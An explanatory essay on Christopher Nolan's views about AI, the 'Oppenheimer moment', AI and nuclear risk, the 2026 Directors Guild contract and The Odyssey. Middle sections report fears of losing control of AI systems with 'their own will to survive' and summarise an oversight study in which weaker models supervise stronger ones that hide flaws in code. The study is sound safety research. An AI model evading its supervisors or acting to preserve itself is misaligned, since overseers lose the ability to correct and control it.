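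A small case from 2024 supports Nolan's point about the "separate entity", because a company tried the excuse he had described. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. When he claimed the money, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and, under ordinary law, ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

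His claim about godlike AI is weaker. Nolan is right that people can use talk of an all-powerful machine to shrug off blame, but such talk can also simply describe a danger, which he barely allows for. A company that calls its own product a possible danger to humanity is not excused if the product does harm. It has probably made its position worse, because it has given a court good evidence that it knew the risk.

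### Did researchers really use the phrase?

Nolan attributed the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to researchers, but news reports soon dropped that attribution. Rolling Stone UK, for instance, ran a headline in which Nolan warns that AI is reaching such a moment. Nolan himself argued for accountability, and one can accept that argument while doubting that AI is anything like the atomic bomb.

Nolan named none of the researchers. Quartz reports him as saying that he had talked to technology experts who were petrified that AI might get out of hand, but doesn't name them either. There is good evidence that such people were thinking about Oppenheimer before the film came out. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told The New York Times that when people used to ask how he could work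 on something dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, though by then he had stopped saying this. In March, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also paraphrased Oppenheimer to the newspaper, saying that technology happens because it is possible, and had mentioned that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday.

Neither man used Nolan's phrase on those occasions, so we still have only Nolan's word that researchers used it. His account of what they were thinking is easier to believe. Hinton was asking himself what he owed the world for his work, as Nolan says researchers were doing. Altman's remark suggests otherwise, since saying that a technology happens because it is possible makes it sound as if nobody decided to build it.

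Some people inside the companies still have this worry. In September 2025, scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among more than 200 people who signed a letter calling for global "red lines" on AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines'* (2025). Ten of the signatories were Nobel laureates.

### If the tool gets out of control

Many people who worry about AI risk think that advanced AI will differ from a tool like a hammer, because it will pursue goals by steps that its users did not choose and may not be able to stop. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, fears that people may lose control of AI systems that have "their own will to survive", according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. If he is right, telling users to be responsible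 will not help much, because they will no longer control the AI.

More than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders said something similar on 29 July 2026, when they signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's power to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI down, a request that the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* finds vague.

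Nolan himself gave a modest example of a tool that does not leave its user in charge. He told Gross that he has never owned a smartphone because he has an addictive personality and would spend all his time on it. He also likes having nothing to do but think when he arrives early for a meeting. Avoiding smartphones is a sensible approach, but few people will be able to avoid AI if their employers, banks and governments all use it.

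The best reply on Nolan's behalf is that people can be responsible for something they do not control at every moment. The common law has long held someone who keeps a tiger liable for the harm it does, however carefully he locked the cage, because he chose to keep it. Similarly, a company that releases a system it cannot control can be held responsible for that decision, even if it did not choose anything the system did afterwards. On this reading, Nolan can accept that AI may not always do as it is told and still deny that this excuses the people who built it.

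This answers the moral objection but leaves a practical one. Damages and prison sentences are imposed after the harm is done, and they deter people only if someone survives to enforce them. For the worst accidents, accountability would have to come before release, through tests that a system must pass or permission that a company must obtain. The rules would also have to specify who is responsible for what. At the panel Nolan listed the person "wielding, programming, putting that AI to use", but these may be three people at three different companies. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program cannot inspect how it was trained, and the programmer cannot know every hospital that will use it. The less a user can predict what a system will do, the more of the blame should fall on its maker, and comparing AI to an ordinary tool tends to obscure this.

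Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the tool view on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. If they are right, Nolan's position needs little change, but the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" evidently doubt that they are.

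### How far AI resembles the bomb

In WIRED, Nolan doubted that the international control Oppenheimer had wanted for atomic energy would carry over to AI. The first atomic bombs cost $2 billion and took thousands of people to build, so an inspector can usually tell when a country is trying to make one. Nolan did not believe that any of this applied to AI.

The comparison with nuclear controls applies a little more than Nolan thought. Anyone can copy a finished AI model like any other file, but training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, therefore proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track the material for bombs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge is already too widespread for such controls to work, and that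 concentrating AI in a few hands would create new dangers. Controlling chips might slow the training of the next model, but it can do very little about a model that people have already downloaded. Nolan had described this problem to Mecklin when they were discussing nuclear weapons and *Tenet*, asking whether anyone can put the toothpaste back in the tube.

The makers of AI are also in a different position from Oppenheimer, who worked for a government that could dismiss him. Companies build and sell today's leading AI systems, and the heads of those companies decide what to release. Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* compares Oppenheimer with Altman, who told Chinese scientists in June 2023 that controlling advanced AI would need "the best minds from around the world". Oppenheimer also wanted to work with rival countries, and his opponents used it against him. But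 he argued for restraint after the bomb existed and had nothing to sell, while Altman was running a company that was racing to build the technology. Altman therefore has more reasons not to act on his own warnings, though he has more power to do so than Oppenheimer had.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Can we become wisdom the preserver of worlds* (2023) pointed out on the eve of the film's release that nobody had conceived AI primarily as a weapon. Governments could agree to have fewer warheads because warheads have hardly any other use, but limiting AI would also deprive people of medicines, software and a good deal of convenience. AI companies also test their products on the public openly, whereas the people living near the Trinity site in 1945 knew nothing about the test. Nolan told Gross he believed the army had warned the governor of New Mexico, without explaining why, that it might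 need to evacuate people.

The comparison works best for the fear of igniting the atmosphere, though the risk from AI is harder to estimate. Bethe could calculate that the danger was near zero because he understood the physics, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of AI. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attempted a first step towards one. It proposed that developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI. The term refers to the physicist to whom Oppenheimer took the alarming calculation in 1942.

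Their experiments used four games in which a weaker AI model tries to supervise a stronger one, for instance by spotting a flaw hidden in computer code. The researchers measured the gap in ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points in every eleven games. They then calculated how well a chain of models would do, each supervising one somewhat stronger than itself. With 400 points between the two ends of the chain, supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and about 9% in a war game. The games are simple and the figures are much less certain than Bethe's, but they suggest that nobody can yet give "near zero" as an answer.

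The immediate danger is less dramatic than the one Nolan feared, that AI would end up in charge of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes a rush to build AI into the networks through which governments command their nuclear forces. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still have only minutes to judge a warning produced by software. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement meets Nolan's demand that a person be responsible, but it does not give that person more time. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls for nuclear states to allow more time for the decision, lower their levels of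 alert and end plans for launching on warning. Its supporters announced it on 16 July, 81 years to the day after the Trinity test.

### Who took up the film and the phrase

The day after *Oppenheimer* opened, Altman, a leading figure in AI, wrote online that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark. He thought *The Social Network* (2010), about the founding of Facebook, had done this for people who start companies. His complaint is odd, because *Oppenheimer* ends with its hero in despair at what he has made.

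Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, drew almost the opposite lesson to Nolan's. In his essay "Our Oppenheimer Moment: The Creation of A.I. Weapons", published in The New York Times on 25 July 2023, he argued that the United States should build such weapons because its adversaries would not stop to debate the matter. He criticised Silicon Valley engineers who refused to do military work, and held that today's programmers have the same duty to their country as the physicists of the 1940s had.

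At a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, used the phrase to argue for restraint. He called the present the Oppenheimer moment of his generation and urged governments to agree on rules while they still could. He wanted people, not machines, to decide who lives and dies. Nolan had made a similar point at the panel, but he had talked mainly about the people who make and use the technology, while Schallenberg was asking for international law.

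The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, gave Nolan one of its Public Service Awards in Washington on 15 November 2023. It was the organisation's first award for a contribution through cinema. The Federation honoured him for bringing the threat of nuclear weapons back into public discussion, and his citation does not mention AI (Federation of American Scientists, 2023). The sociologist Alondra Nelson also received an award that evening, partly for her work on governing AI.

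People now often quote Nolan's remark about the researchers. TechRadar reprinted it three years later in *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*, when he had a new film to promote.

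## The Directors Guild, The Odyssey and his statements on AI in 2026

### From board member to president

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) bargains over pay, health insurance and working conditions for more than 19,500 people, many of whom are not directors. According to the DGA, its main contract with the studios also covers assistant directors, who plan the shooting schedule and run the set, and unit production managers, who look after budgets and logistics. A second contract, for live and taped television, includes stage managers.

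Nolan joined the guild in 2001 and has sat on its national board since 2015. He also chairs its AI committee. The guild set up the committee in 2023 to study where the technology was going and make sure directors were properly paid for their work, according to *Christopher Nolan calls current AI protections “not enough” for directors*. On 20 September 2025, delegates to the guild's convention elected him president by acclamation, without a counted vote (DGA, 2025). He succeeded Lesli Linka Glatter, who had served for four years.

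Nolan took over the Directors Guild at a bad time for its members. At a press conference in early 2026, he discussed a 35% fall in television production employment, according to No Film School's *Christopher Nolan on Leading the DGA Through Hollywood’s Identity Crisis*. He wanted studios to disclose when they used synthetic material and to pay the people whose work they used to train AI.

In February he told the trade paper Deadline, "We have excellent protections, but that's not enough." *Christopher Nolan Says Directors Aren’t Entirely Protected Against AI* quotes him as saying that directors also needed a voice in how the industry used AI and in the law governing it. His reason was partly financial. Studios usually own a film's copyright, while directors receive residuals, which are further payments when the film is shown again or sold to a new outlet. Directors therefore depend on the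 studios to get a good price for work they do not own.

The "excellent protections" dated from June 2023, when the guild settled with the studios while the writers were on strike. According to *DGA Delivers Details of Contract Terms on Artificial Intelligence*, the contract established that generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on existing examples) is not a "person" and so cannot take over the duties of guild members. A studio may not use it for the creative elements of a film without consulting the director. The two sides also agreed to meet twice a year to discuss AI.

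### The contract of 2026

Russell Hollander, the guild's senior employee, was chief negotiator in its 2026 contract talks, although No Film School had written that Nolan was leading them. The directors Jon Avnet and Karen Gaviola chaired a committee of 70 members. The guild began talks on 11 May with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies, and reached a deal on 9 June, according to the DGA (2026). Members ratified the deal on 25 June. It runs for four years instead of the usual three.

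Nolan's role was to speak for the guild. In a statement the DGA published on 12 June, he presented the deal to members and said its priorities had been the health plan, jobs and security as AI spread. The contract keeps the rule that a person must do guild members' work and adds several new terms on AI.

Suppose a studio wants to use AI to generate a shot of a harbour burning down for an episode of a television drama. Fuster (2026), in *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, reports that the studio must tell a candidate for director, while negotiating with her, whether and how the production will use AI. If she dislikes the plan, she can ask for changes or turn the job down.

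Once a director has the job, the studio must consult her before it uses AI on a shot, but it does not need her consent. According to the DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights*, a summary for directors of single episodes, a studio needs the director's consent to make a scripted stunt more difficult but only has to consult her about using generative AI.

The guild sums up the new rule as "footage is footage", meaning that the director directs the images whether they come from a camera, a computer or anything else. For a shot of a burning building, she decides how the fire looks, where the camera seems to be and when the roof falls in, and she instructs the artist who operates the software. An executive who typed the prompts himself and put the result in the episode would presumably be breaking the contract. A studio that let the software choose the shots would presumably be breaking it too,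 because a person must do a director's work.

If the studio thinks of the burning harbour only during editing, the director still has the right to take part, because her post-production rights apply whatever technology the studio uses. But producers can change an episode, including its AI shots, after she has delivered her cut. The guild says the contract gives directors "control" over AI footage, but for a television director this control is as limited as her control over the rest of the episode.

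If the studio later licenses the finished episode to a company that trains AI, it must tell the guild. It must also meet the guild to bargain over any payment due to members, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. The studios must pay for a programme to train guild members in using AI, due to start by the end of 2026. Directors who have never used the software may need this training to exercise their right to direct generated shots effectively.

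### Money and copyright

Nolan got the disclosure he had asked for, but the guild did not get a share of the studios' revenue from AI models that the public can use. Fuster reports that the AMPTP refused to concede this, arguing that studios had not yet worked out how to make money by licensing films to AI companies and that it did not want to bargain over hypothetical deals. It could point to Disney's plan to launch such a service with OpenAI, which collapsed when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator.

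The studios' argument is reasonable for 2026 but less so for a contract that lasts until 2030. If licensing becomes profitable in 2028, the guild will have a right to bargain but no agreed percentage to start from, and unions usually promise not to strike during a contract. The writers and actors accepted similar terms. The law firm Jackson Lewis's *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes the writers' version, which requires written notice when a studio licenses scripts for training and gives the union a chance to discuss compensation.

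The training clause also depends on a licence. If an AI company copies a film without permission, the studio has nothing to report and no income to share. Nolan addressed this problem on 7 November 2026, praising the contract's "excellent language and guardrails" but saying the guild was now concentrating on "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights", because the guild could not protect them itself (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*). His latest film, *The Odyssey*, carries a notice forbidding its use to train AI (*Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*).

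Studios have their own reasons to defend their copyrights, and Disney and Universal had already sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025. Studios and directors share an interest in stopping people from copying films without paying, but when a studio sells the rights itself, it wants to keep the money. The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026), an article on a campaigning site for musicians, supports Nolan, arguing that companies often own copyrights that other people's talent made valuable.

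### *The Odyssey*

Universal released *The Odyssey* in July 2026, three weeks after the guild's members ratified their contract. Matt Damon plays Odysseus, who takes ten years to get home from the Trojan War. The film is the first feature shot entirely with IMAX film cameras. Nolan had previously used other cameras for many dialogue scenes because the noise of IMAX cameras drowned out the actors. For this film, IMAX developed a soundproof housing that let him record whispered lines at close range.

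*The Odyssey* lasts 173 minutes and reportedly cost about $250 million. According to TechSpot, the scenes with the Cyclops, a one-eyed giant, combine several physical tricks with computer graphics.

*The Odyssey* had grossed $1.79 billion worldwide by late October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*. That is about seven times its budget and far more than any of Nolan's earlier films. IMAX showings sold out for months, and awards forecasters considered it a likely favourite for the next Oscars, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The loudest complaint was about casting. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and other right-wing commentators objected to Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, playing Helen of Troy.

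### What Nolan said in July 2026

Nolan discussed AI during a press tour, as he had in 2023, but this time he talked less about weapons and more about films. On 10 July, Lindsay (2026) reported in *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* that Nolan thought the technology had reached Hollywood just as young people were rejecting it. Nolan praised the practical ingenuity of Kane Parsons and Curry Barker, two young directors who had found their first audiences on YouTube. Their film-making differs somewhat from his. Parsons made his popular *Backrooms* shorts largely with Blender, a free computer animation program, and his success suggests that young viewers will accept digital images when they can tell that somebody took trouble over them.

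In an interview with AFP in Paris, published by the Oman Observer as *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan*, Nolan said he had never seen a technology so popular with investors and technology companies "that the public has so thoroughly rejected". He said young people had coined the term "AI slop" for low-quality material made with generative AI. He expected AI to give film-makers useful "imaging tools", but called the idea that it would replace people and their creativity wholesale "a nonsense".

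On a podcast on 14 July, the French journalist Hugo Travers asked Nolan about comparisons between AI and the Trojan horse, the hollow wooden statue in which Greek soldiers hid to get inside Troy. Nolan replied that this horse was "made of glass" and that everyone could see the Greeks inside. Dawn's *Christopher Nolan says AI is a 'Trojan horse'* (2026) reports that he called young people's scepticism very healthy and said the public should question the motives of those promoting AI. His argument in 2023 had been about the duties of people who make and use AI, but here he also gave the public a responsibility.

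Other famous directors disagree with him and with one another. Dunn (2026) reports in *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* that George Lucas calls AI "progress". Artists criticized Martin Scorsese for becoming an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs. Guillermo del Toro has said that he would rather die than use generative AI.

### Has the public rejected AI?

People distrust AI, but they also use it. A Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025 found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, which fits Nolan's impression of young people.

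Usage figures contradict the claim that people had "thoroughly rejected" the technology. Pew had found earlier that year that 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all adults. In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

Nolan's claim is more plausible if he means AI as entertainment. Many people will ask a chatbot to explain a tax form and still object to a film made by similar software. "AI slop" is a popular insult, and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025. Young people did not coin it on their own, however. Simon Willison, an experienced British programmer, did much to spread this use of the word in 2024. In November 2026 Nolan complained that "AI" was "too big a catchall term", and his remarks in July would have been more accurate if he had specified which uses of AI he meant.

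The surveys are also relevant to his joke about the glass horse. In Virgil's version of the story, a priest named Laocoön warns the Trojans that the horse is a trick, but they pull it into the city anyway. Seeing the danger may not stop people from accepting AI either, if half of the public is worried about it and hundreds of millions of people use it every week.

### Can AI replace film-makers?

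On 22 July, after weeks of attacking Nolan's film as "woke", Musk promised that Grok, his company's AI system, would make a full-length version by the end of the year. *Musk's Grok Releases First "Odyssey" Episode* (Franklin, 2026) quotes his promise that it would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". It is unclear what historical accuracy would mean here, since the poem includes mythical creatures such as the Cyclops.

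A seven-minute video titled "Episode 1", about 4% of the length of Nolan's film, appeared on 23 October. No second episode seems to have followed by early December, which leaves less than a month to meet the promise. Viewers mocked the abrupt cuts, plastic-looking characters and modern English dialogue, although some thought the video was a good step forward for AI video. Vargas (2026), in *Grok’s AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, found the ancient landscapes convincing but the faces interchangeable and the performances robotic. Vargas's assessment roughly matches Nolan's prediction that AI would be good for images and poor as a substitute for people.

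The episode's credits name a director, Dev Walker, and Wonder Studios, a company founded in 2025 that has raised more than $15 million to make films with AI. A person still had to decide what Odysseus should do and which generated clips to keep.

This one film is not enough to judge the whole technology by. Feature-length AI films such as *Hell Grind* already exist. *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (Patton, 2026) reports that its makers at Higgsfield now teach their method for free and share their prompts. Length is therefore no longer the obstacle, and the faces and voices will probably improve well before the directors' contract expires. Some people in the industry are already planning for this. In August, a group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy, including Oscar winners, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley, published a framework in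 favour of AI that stays under human control, according to *First Look* (Rushfield, 2026).

Nolan is probably right that AI will not replace film-makers "wholesale" soon, but most of his guild's members have reason to worry anyway, because a studio can keep the director and still employ far fewer people. If it generates the burning harbour with AI, it does not need a crew on location for three nights or assistant directors to organise them. This does not break the rule that a person must do guild members' work, because no software has taken over the assistant directors' duties. There is less of that work to do, and none of the AI terms the guild has announced requires a studio to make up the loss.
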